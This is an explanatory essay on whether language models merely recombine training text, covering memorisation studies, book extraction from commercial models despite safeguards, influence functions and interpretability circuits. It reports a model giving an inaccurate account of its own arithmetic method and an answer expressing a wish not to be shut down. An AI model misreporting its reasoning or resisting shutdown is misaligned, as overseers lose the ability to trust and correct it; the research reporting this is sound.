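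The explanation becomes circular if a defender says that "statistics" always meant the probabilities with which people would continue a text, including texts nobody has written yet, rather than counts. If most people who tried the question about 37 passengers would write "eight", then "eight" is the likely continuation. This definition covers every context, but "the model picks the likely continuation" now means that the model picks what a competent writer would put, which is the ability we wanted to explain.

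Commenters on the forum post *Memetic Judo #3* (2023) disagreed about what "token prediction" means. One argued that it could describe any function from observations to actions, including a program that writes out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on request. Another replied that predicting tokens from the statistical regularities of a training text is narrower, and an unreliable way to reach the truth. The phrase rules out almost nothing in the broad sense, and might rule out a great deal in the narrow sense, but only once someone specifies which regularities count.

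Another way to fill the gap is to appeal to similarity and say that, in a new context, the model does whatever followed in the most similar old ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner for relying on similarity like this. Skinner held that people repeat what has brought them rewards. When someone did something new and sensible, Skinner would suppose that "similar" behaviour had been rewarded in the past. Dennett imagines two chess computers that improve their own programs by playing each other all night, while nobody records the games. To predict a move the next morning, Skinner would have to work out the best move himself. He could then add that the night's games must have reinforced moves like it, but he couldn't say how they were alike.

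The same criticism applies to "the model saw something similar in training" if we can tell which passages are similar only by working out the right answer first. It doesn't apply to the neighbour search of Khandelwal and colleagues, in which a network computes the similarity before anyone supplies the next word. But the selection rule is what needs explaining, and the network's way of measuring similarity is a large part of that rule.

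### When moving a question is progress

Every explanation leaves something unexplained, so moving a question is not a fault in itself. The standard example of moving it badly comes from Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, in which a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Leibniz made fun of the same habit, as Dennett recalls, by imagining a watch that tells the time through a time-telling faculty and has no need of wheels. The doctor's answer does at least place the cause in the opium rather than, for instance, in the patient's expectations, but it gives no hint of how the opium works.

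Cummins suggests how to judge whether such an explanation achieves anything. To explain an ability, one breaks it down into lesser abilities and describes how they work together. The explanation is more interesting if the lesser abilities are much simpler than the original, if they are different in kind, and if their organisation accounts for much of the original ability. An assembly line shows how people with few skills can make a complicated product, because each of them does an easy task and the line is planned so that the tasks together produce it. Multiplying 27 by 32 breaks down into steps like 2 times 7 and 5 plus 1, and a procedure for ordering them.

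The recombination claim partly meets Cummins's standard, because copying a fragment is much simpler than answering a question and is a different kind of task. But Cummins adds that the wider the gap between what the parts do and what the whole does, the more sophisticated the organisation has to be to close it. So the simpler the fragments are, the more a defender of the claim has to say about how the model combines them, and saying it does so "statistically" explains little.

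An explanation is worse when it relies on a part that is as capable as the whole. Skinner complained about a television programme in which a pinprick to the finger sends a signal to a screen in the brain, where a little man wakes up, looks at the screen and pulls a lever to move the finger away. Explaining the little man would take another film, presumably with another little man in it, and so on without end.

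Dennett agreed with Skinner about this, though about little else. In a 1975 paper that opens with Valéry's remark about the two inventors, he turned the complaint into a condition that any theory of the mind must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence. Valéry's chooser, as described, fails this condition because it "recognises" what is valuable. It would meet the condition if someone could break it down into parts that don't need to recognise value. Dennett's model for this was natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without any intelligence doing the selecting.

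This condition also rules out an answer that critics of the recombination claim might give, which is that a model picks the right combination because it understands the question. Suppose you ask a designer how a chess program figured out that it should move its knight, and the designer replies that the program recognised that its opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook. This may be a good way to talk about the program, and it may help you predict the next move, but as Dennett says, you wanted to know how anyone could build a machine that recognises things. Even if a model both understands the question and recombines its training text, saying so doesn't explain the rule by which it selects a combination.

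Dennett (2001) returned to the problem in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, using a remark by William Poundstone about the old fantasy of a monkey typing *Hamlet* by accident. Crediting the play to Shakespeare rather than chance "only transfers the problem", because Shakespeare also had to come from somewhere. Dennett thinks that such a transfer can still be progress. What he calls a crane is a product of earlier trial and error that makes later searching faster. A skyhook would be a miraculous source of good designs with no such history. Explaining *Hamlet* by Shakespeare is fine if Shakespeare was a crane, since we can then ask what built him.

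To work out who did the searching, Dennett imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If the finished play was already in the creature's memory, Frankenstein is the author. If the creature only ran a spell-checker over the stored text, it deserves a tiny share of the credit. But if Frankenstein gave it only memories and a strong desire to write a play, and it then tried out ideas, criticised them and threw most of them away, it did much of the choosing itself.

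A language model and the people who wrote its training text likewise share the choosing behind the model's answer. The objection that the explanation only moves the mystery to the choosing is strongest where those people did little of it.

### From "it recombines" to "it doesn't reason"

People who say that a model just recombines text usually also want to conclude that it isn't reasoning. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a common mistake in such arguments, which they call the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to argue that a system can't have a mental ability simply because its operations can also be described in less impressive terms, such as statistical calculation. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner accept that the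 argument can become valid if there is evidence that a system of that description can't have the ability.

Whether the recombination claim falls into this trap depends on what the fragments are. "It only multiplies matrices" is true of good and bad models alike, so we can't infer from it what a particular model can do. If "It only copies strings of at least fifteen words" were true, it would be the kind of evidence Millière and Buckner ask for, because such a program could answer the question about 37 passengers only if suitable strings already existed. This evidence disappears as the fragments become more abstract. Millière and Buckner think that models blend patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce new outputs. They note that many empiricist philosophers have seen flexible copying of abstract patterns as a possible basis for intelligence and even creativity.

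*Memetic Judo #3* also accepts that models replicate and mash together patterns, but denies that this rules out general intelligence. It argues that the brain is a physical system, that mathematical functions can approximate any physical system, and that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that no network could be intelligent, but it shows at most that suitable weights exist, not that training on text will find them. One commenter objected that a particular type of network might lack abilities that networks in general can have.

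In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. Both start from facts about how developers trained a model or how it produces its output. The conclusion of a superfluity argument is that these facts already explain the output, so we don't need to bring in reasoning, belief or experience. The conclusion of an exclusion argument is that reasoning (or whatever is in dispute) cannot be the explanation, because the model lacks something necessary for it. Grzankowski and colleagues classify Bender's argument about meaning as an exclusion argument, because it relies on the fact that the training text never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

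An argument that one explanation makes another superfluous works only if accepting one means rejecting the other. Often it doesn't. Most people think that what a person does can be correctly explained both by describing neurons and by describing beliefs. Similarly, explaining a model's answers by its training on prediction doesn't obviously rule out explaining them by reasoning. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, and a model might learn logic by doing many such exercises.

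The deflating explanation also has to be the better one. It usually has the advantage of assuming less, but this decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the Sally-Anne task, a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, followed by a question about where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly, someone who thinks it can track what people believe will expect it to pass other tests of that ability, while someone who thinks it is matching surface patterns will expect small changes in the story to make it fail. The explanation that developers trained it to predict the next token is compatible with both results.

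This is a good argument, but it relies heavily on prediction, and Cummins gives examples of predicting without explaining and of explaining without predicting. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. We understand why a falling leaf swirls, but we can't hope to predict its path. A defender could therefore claim that next-token training explains a model's answers as mechanics explains the leaf's motion. The difference is that we know which forces act on the leaf and how they combine to move it, whereas to have the equivalent knowledge of a language model we would need to know its selection rule.

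Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some superfluity arguments are plausible. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would presumably produce such descriptions whether or not it had any, so training seems to explain them well enough. It is less clear that this argument works for a correct answer to a new problem, because the training text contains examples of correct reasoning but not that answer.

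The relocation objection is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that recombination makes reasoning superfluous, because recombination can only do that if it already explains the good answers. The objection doesn't apply to exclusion arguments, which say that models lack something reasoning requires. Someone might hold, for example, that reasoning requires explicit rules and symbols, and that no selection rule made of weights could qualify. That person has to defend the requirement and give evidence that models fail to meet it, but doesn't have to explain how models get things right. Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for such arguments bleak, because cognitive science is too young to settle what mental abilities require. That seems too strong, since a disputed requirement may still turn out to be correct.

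### Simple rules can find rare arrangements

The rarity of good combinations rules out blind picking, but a simple procedure can also find a rare combination, so the relocation objection doesn't show that a model's selection rule is intelligent. For example, a pack of 52 cards can be in about $8 \times 10^{67}$ different orders, and only one of them has the suits in a chosen sequence, each running from ace to king. A simple rule finds that order from any starting point: swap any two neighbouring cards that are the wrong way round, and repeat until there are none. This never takes more than 1,326 swaps.

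Writing good answers is harder than sorting cards. It's easy to check whether two cards are in the right order, but nobody has a short test for whether a sentence belongs in a good answer to an arbitrary question. This makes it less likely that a short rule would be enough to write good answers, but doesn't rule one out. Our ignorance of the rule isn't evidence of intelligence either, just as failing to work out a card trick isn't evidence that the magician can read minds.

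Good answers alone won't reveal the rule either. Cummins describes two machines that multiply equally well, one by the usual schoolbook method and the other by repeated addition. The machine that adds repeatedly takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, and this side effect shows which method it uses. Researchers have to look for similar clues in a language model's mistakes, its answers to unfamiliar questions, and its internal computations. If they found that a short list of pattern-matching tricks could predict both a model's successes and its failures on new questions, that would answer the relocation objection and make the recombination claim a much better explanation than it is now.

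## How much of what a model writes can be traced to its training text?

When people ask chatbots for ordinary writing, roughly a tenth of the output consists of strings of at least eight or nine words that already exist on the web. Some models can also reproduce nearly all of a famous novel. These measurements cover exact matches, which are easier to find than altered copies. A borrowed method or idea may share no wording with its source, so tracing it takes a different technique.

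### Exact strings in everyday writing

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on changing a tyre. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for every stretch of at least 50 characters that the models had reproduced verbatim, discounting anything a model could have copied from the request. They used the web text as a stand-in because the companies don't disclose their training text. It ended in March 2022, so the true overlap is probably somewhat higher.

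Such stretches made up about 7 per cent of what the Gemini models wrote and just over 15 per cent of what Claude 3 Opus wrote, with the other models in between. Logs of real conversations with older models gave similar rates. About 2.5 per cent of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus once wrote out 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing passages from several sources joined together, so the recombination claim is literally true of them.

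The overlap depends heavily on the task. It averaged over 27 per cent for encyclopedia entries, while half of the short stories contained no 50-character match. Models' news reports about events from before the end of their training overlapped with the web almost twice as much as their reports about later events. Conventional news phrasing would presumably affect both kinds of report equally, so some of the difference must come from memory of particular articles.

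People copy less than models do, at least when they aren't plagiarising. For stories and explanations written in response to the same prompts, the median overlap was zero for human writers and as high as 7.5 per cent for some models. Film reviews were an exception, with a human average of over 7 per cent. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 human reviews with the most overlap and found that 122 contained text copied from older reviews.

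A 50-character match is weak evidence of copying on its own. GPT-4o produced a phrase about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages, which looks like memory. But another match was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. The remaining 85 to 93 per cent of the text is not all new wording either, since nearly every text, by a person or a model, contained a 30-character match.

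In a side experiment, Aerni and colleagues added an instruction not to reproduce existing text, and the overlap for Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16 per cent to around 6 per cent. The instruction did not change the weights or anything stored in them. How much a model copies therefore depends partly on how it selects its output, which the context can change.

For a few models, researchers can search the actual training text instead of a stand-in. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything it used to train its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. The tool extends the infini-gram software. From each position in a model's answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text, and it drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then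 keeps the runs that are least likely by word frequency alone (one for every twenty tokens of the answer) and shows the documents that contain them.

When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in at least ten training documents. When the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model also solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training text.

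Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. A document can share wording with the output but be about a different subject. An expert rated the relevance of the documents an early version of the tool retrieved, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top five for each answer averaged 1.43.

### Whole books

Copyright lawsuits have produced much better evidence about long copies. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public, and found that both sides in these lawsuits describe models too simply. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe models as machines that store their books and recombine them, while the companies describe models as holding only statistical correlations.

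The researchers moved through each book a few characters at a time. At each point they computed the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of the book, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. A low threshold is reasonable because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 tries. As a check, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, the most predictable of its roughly 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

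Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train it. For most of the 200 books tested, the memorised passages covered less than 2 per cent of the text, but they covered 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. The model could write out the whole 304-page Harry Potter book in one go, almost without error. Less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, could be recovered from any of the models tested.

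Fame probably matters because people quote famous books all over the web, so a model is trained on the same sentences many times. The developer's choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B memorised passages covering 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output, but the text can still be in the model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures aren't a ranking. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than a tenth of the text.

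One response is that the person typing the request does the copying. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that anyone who measures a toothpick in exactly the right way, and translates the result into English, can find today's *New York Times* on it. This is the relocation objection applied to memorisation, because the text comes from the choice of measurement. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reject the comparison between the toothpick and a model. They define a piece of training text as memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, and they argue that the copy is in the model whether or not anyone asks for it. The amount of information supports them, because measuring the toothpick takes as much information as the newspaper contains, whereas a few opening words can't contain a 304-page novel, so the rest has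 to come from the weights.

When a model recites a novel, the recombination claim explains nearly everything about the output, since the novelist chose the words. But a model can memorize only a small part of its training text, because it doesn't have the capacity to store more.

### How much text a model can hold

Measuring how much text a model has memorized requires ruling out that it is working the text out from patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did this by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 carries 704. A model that predicts the tokens better than chance must have stored information about them, and the size of the improvement shows how many bits.

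As the researchers increased the amount of random text, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of a weight's digits don't seem to be usable for storage.

The first section's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, that it could hold at most an eighth of its training text, generously assumed that all 16 bits of each weight were available. With 3.6 bits per parameter, and the same 7 terabytes for the compressed training text of 15 trillion tokens, the shares for the three sizes of Llama 3.1 are much smaller:

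| Parameters | Storage capacity | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 0.05% |
| 70 billion | 32 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| 405 billion | 182 gigabytes | 2.6% |

These figures are rough. The random-token experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters, and other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for its own models in a similar test. But no plausible correction would let a model store most of its training text. To do that, even the largest model in the table would need about 140 bits per parameter, and each weight has only 16 bits.

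By the same arithmetic, a model has enough capacity to memorise any particular book, or even a large library. A novel of half a million characters compresses to about 58 kilobytes at the rate used above. A 70-billion-parameter model that stored nothing else would have room for more than 500,000 such novels, and Books3 contains fewer than 200,000. *Sandman Slim* is therefore missing from Llama 3.1 70B even though it would fit. The model has to use the same weights for everything else it does, and training does little to reinforce the exact wording of a book that rarely appears in the training text.

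Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once there was more text than a model could store, the model memorised less and predicted unseen text better. One theory is that a model that can't store passages separately has to learn what they have in common.

### Near copies

A search for exact strings can miss copied text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested one such tool, OLMoTrace, on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than fifteen. Longer snippets contain more of the changed names, and each one breaks the match into shorter pieces that appear in many unrelated programs. A model that copied a program and renamed all the variables would therefore look more original than it was.

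Altered copies of a passage also matter during training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, generated artificial 100-token passages and added them to the text for a further round of training. Some models got several exact copies of a passage, while others got one exact copy and several altered ones. The researchers then measured how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities whether it had trained on the passage. From this they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact copy's effect.

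In models with one to three billion parameters, a copy of a passage with ten of its 100 tokens replaced counted for about 0.6 of an exact copy. A copy with half of its tokens replaced counted for between 0.13 and 0.19. Another test cut the passage into runs of twenty tokens. The runs counted for 0.48 of an exact copy when they were scattered separately through the training text, and for 0.83 when they stayed in order with one random token between each run and the next. The model had evidently learned something about how the runs fit together, as well as the runs themselves.

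A long passage in a model's memory may draw on many slightly different versions in the training text. Matthieu Meeus, who worked on the study, describes these sources as "fragments that look different but share a common core" in an article by Ntumba (2026), *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*. This is perhaps the nearest thing in the research to a literal mosaic. Such versions are common. In one large training collection, even after duplicate documents had been removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the tokens changed.

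The common core was mostly wording. The model remembered the original only slightly better when the replacement tokens preserved its sense than when they were random. Shilov and colleagues similarly found that paraphrases helped mainly when they reused the original words. These results fit Bender and colleagues' talk of linguistic forms better than most of the evidence does, but they concern how well fairly small models retain one particular passage, not how a model answers a question.

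### Copies of text the model never saw

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B, a model whose training text is public, the start of a list of medical abbreviations. The model spelled out "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next few entries exactly as they appeared in a training document. That sequence occurred only once in the training text, but a version of the model saved before training reached that document produced the same words. The match alone therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the sequence from that document.

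The abbreviations have fixed meanings, which other medical texts also spell out, and the layout of such a list is easy to continue. A model that has learned the meanings and the layout can produce the same string as an author who knew them.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives more examples, from models whose training text had been filtered to remove the exact passages. One model continued a list of dates from "Friday, December 19" to the end of the following week. In another example, the model completed a list of American presidents and their terms of office with Jefferson's and Madison's. Continuing the dates requires only counting, but the presidents' terms are facts that must have come from other documents. So only the second example is recombination, and only if facts count as fragments of the training text.

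A model can complete a passage from its training text without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from a collection of web text and trained models on increasing amounts of it. With enough text, the models could complete passages they had trained on about as often as passages they hadn't, so whatever let them complete the unseen passages was enough to explain their success on the training passages. Morris and colleagues also point out that a model that gives all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the number or calculated it, and we can't tell which from the digits alone.

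"Copy" can mean that two strings match, or that one exists because of the other. Finding a model's output in its training text shows only that the strings match. To show that the passage caused the output, we need to know whether the model would have written the same thing if the passage had been missing. The Stanford researchers test this by continuing a model's training in two nearly identical ways, with the passage included in only one. The passages from the Harry Potter book almost certainly came from the training text, because a model that hadn't seen the novel would be very unlikely to produce them. Nobody has checked Aerni and colleagues' 50-character matches one by one, and their comparisons with human writers and with later news events show only that memory accounts for some of the overlap.

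Even real memorisation can involve more than replaying stored text. Many models can finish the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The Stanford AI Lab found that a model still did so when the sentence was changed to be about "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive". When the researchers altered the model's internal numbers at different points in the text, "thank" depended on the opening names, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". The model may store only some of the words in a passage and fill in the others as it would in any sentence.

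### Tracing methods and ideas

If a model has learned from a textbook how to round up, its answer may share no distinctive wording with the book. A researcher can still ask which training passages, if removed or repeated, would most change the probability of the answer. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model once for each passage, which is far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result instead:

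$\text{influence} \approx \nabla \log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(\text{passage})$.

The last term is the direction in which more training on the passage would push the weights. The middle term, which takes a great deal of computation, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training text constrains the weights in each direction. The first term converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the answer's probability. A passage has a high influence if training on it would make the answer more likely, whether or not the passage and the answer share any words.

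Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) summarises a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They reasoned that the most influential passages for an answer should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer if the model spliced together sequences from its training text, and should be related to it more abstractly if the model had learned something more general.

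A small share of the training text accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer. But the influence of any single passage was far smaller than the information in an ordinary sentence, so the models didn't seem to be reciting individual passages token by token.

The training passages that most influenced the largest model were different in kind from those that most influenced the smallest. For an answer expressing a wish not to be shut down, the smallest model's most influential passages shared strings such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant, while the largest model's were about survival or about AIs with human-like emotions. For a mathematical word problem, the smallest model's top passage had little in common with the problem except the word "clip", while the largest model's explained how to solve a similar one. The researchers also translated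 the answer about being shut down into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, much more so in the larger models, and shared strings can't explain much of that influence.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic illustrates the trend with only a handful of answers, the influence scores are approximations, and the models had no post-training. Still, as models get bigger, the fragments that influence them look less like strings of text and more like methods and ideas. The trend is a problem for the recombination claim, which explains least when the fragments are methods and ideas.

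### A familiar piece in the right place

None of these techniques measures how well a model selects what to write. In the competition solution, the line that gives 210 ways of choosing four things from ten was an exact copy of a line in the post-training text. That text contains many other calculations, most of which would have been useless for this problem. OLMoTrace can show where the line occurs in the training text, but not how the model came to use it in the solution.

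A low overlap score doesn't show that a model chose its words well, either. Random words, like most of what Swift's engine would produce, rarely match a training text for long, so an answer can be completely original and still useless. A doctor's correct advice to a patient, on the other hand, may consist entirely of stock phrases.

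## What does the choosing inside a model?

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can record every number it computes to produce the next token. The rule for choosing that token is therefore fully available, as billions of weights and the arithmetic that uses them, but people can't read it in that form. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "we know exactly what is happening on a mathematical level", but that we don't know what it means.

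Researchers have made progress on this question by looking for circuits, groups of components inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best evidence for a circuit comes from interfering with it. For example, if a group of numbers inside the model represents Texas, replacing it with the numbers for California should change the model's answer predictably.

### Layers and attention

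Each layer of a model adds something to the list of numbers for every token of the text so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, describes how these lists change from layer to layer. At the first layer, a list holds little more than the identity of its token. After the last layer, one multiplication turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

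Two kinds of component add to the lists. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that one kind works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, simple units that respond to certain patterns in a list by adding something to it. The other kind, attention, moves information from one position to another.

A single attention component is called a head. At every position it computes three shorter lists, known as the query, the key and the value. To update the current position, the head multiplies its query entry by entry with the key of each position up to that point and adds up the results, which gives each position a score. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

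$\text{weight}_j = \dfrac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$,

where $q$ is the current query and $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ (real models also scale the scores down first). If three positions score 4, 1 and 0, the first gets 94 per cent of the weight. Finally, the head adds up the values in these proportions and writes the result into the current list.

This is much like the neighbour search of Khandelwal and colleagues, except that the head searches the text it is processing instead of a store of training text. The weights that produce the queries and keys determine what counts as a match. One head might match a verb to its subject, and another might match a closing bracket to its opening bracket.

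### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a story mentions a Professor Quillby, whose name appears nowhere in the training text, and the software splits the name into the tokens "Quill" and "by". Two hundred words later, the text reaches "Professor Quill". Two attention heads in different layers can supply the rest of the name:

1. In an earlier layer, a head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The list for the first "by" now also contains the information that "Quill" came before it.
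2. In a later layer, a second head computes a query at the new "Quill" that matches any position preceded by "Quill". Most of its weight goes to the first "by".
3. The second head copies the identity of that token into the current list, which raises the probability of "by".

Researchers call the second head an induction head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of such heads in the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in 2022. They explored whether induction heads are the main mechanism by which models pick up patterns from the text they are given. The evidence was strongest for very small models.

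For this circuit, the recombination claim is nearly right. The circuit uses the procedure that Shannon followed by hand with his book. The fragment is an exact string, and the selection rule is short enough to write down. But the fragment comes from the story, and in this case it doesn't appear in the training text. Only the procedure comes from training, and it works just as well on names that nobody has used before.

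Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match similar text instead of identical text, such as one that lines up a sentence with its translation. These heads are harder to describe as copying, because their output depends on what the model treats as similar.

### Adding by turning a dial

A circuit can also produce answers that aren't anywhere in the text it is processing. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on clock addition, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and then worked out from its weights how it got its answers.

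The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so nine is a turn of 270 degrees and five a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and another 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network stored the sine and cosine of each angle and combined them with the identities taught in school, such as

$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.

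It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ equals the sum of $a$ and $b$:

$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(k\,\theta\,(a+b-c)\big)$,

where $\theta$ is the angle of one hour and each $k$ is a different speed of turning. With only one speed, the right answer scores 1 and the hours on either side of it score 0.87, which is too close for comfort. If the network adds a second dial that turns five times as fast, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied likewise used several speeds.

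This is about as complete an account of a selection rule as anyone has. It explains why the network gets sums right that weren't in its training data, and every part of it is ordinary mathematics, such as cosines. But the network was tiny and did only clock arithmetic, so it shows what training can produce rather than what a chatbot does.

### Sums by rules of thumb

Models trained on ordinary text seem to add less elegantly. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several of them do arithmetic and found many neurons that each implement a narrow rule of thumb, rather than a general procedure or a store of memorised sums. One neuron might respond when the first number falls in a certain range and raise the probability of the answers that fit. No single rule gives the answer, but the right number tends to be the one that the most rules support.

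Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they first trained a replacement that is easier to interpret. It is made up of 30 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a type of number. They could then trace which features had contributed to an answer.

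For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another path used only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to a feature for answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together pick out 95. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the explanation given in schoolbooks, but the researchers found no such steps in the model. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of its selection rule.

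These findings give some support to the suspicion that models rely on a collection of narrow rules. Such a collection can have gaps, and it would probably fail on sums that few of the rules cover. But the rules take much less storage than a separate answer for every sum. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits. The model can also use its table of last digits in text that looks nothing like a sum.

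One of those places was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding 6 and 9 became active just before the year of publication. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the year was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. A reference is a pattern with slots for a journal, a volume, a page and a year. The pattern doesn't determine the year, and at least in this case the model filled it in partly by addition.

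### Two facts and an unwritten step

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The trace suggested that the model had both memorised a similar sentence and worked out that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", while a more direct path ran alongside.

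They tested this by changing the features in the original model and watching the output:

| What the researchers changed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Suppressed the features for Dallas | The capital of another state |
| Suppressed the features for naming a capital | Something other than a capital |
| Replaced the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

The last change is the most informative. The features for California came from a question about Oakland, yet they worked with the rest of the circuit to produce California's capital, Sacramento. The question still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised sentence about Dallas would still have ended in "Austin".

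Both facts are in the training text, so one can call "Austin" a recombination of them. The circuit adds an account of how the model chose these two facts from the millions it could have used. The neighbour search that Geng and colleagues tested had trouble with this kind of question because it looked for a single passage resembling the whole question. Claude 3.5 Haiku first computed "Texas", which the question didn't mention, and used that to find the second fact.

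The model handles words in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active in the middle layers for all three. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, so it evidently wasn't splicing together three separate sets of strings.

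Newer models also go through steps that never appear in their output. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. They read the intermediate layers with a method that lists the words the model is disposed to produce later. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, and then the final layers switched to the rest of "crookedly". When the researchers suppressed this kind of content, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

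### Choosing the rhyme before the line

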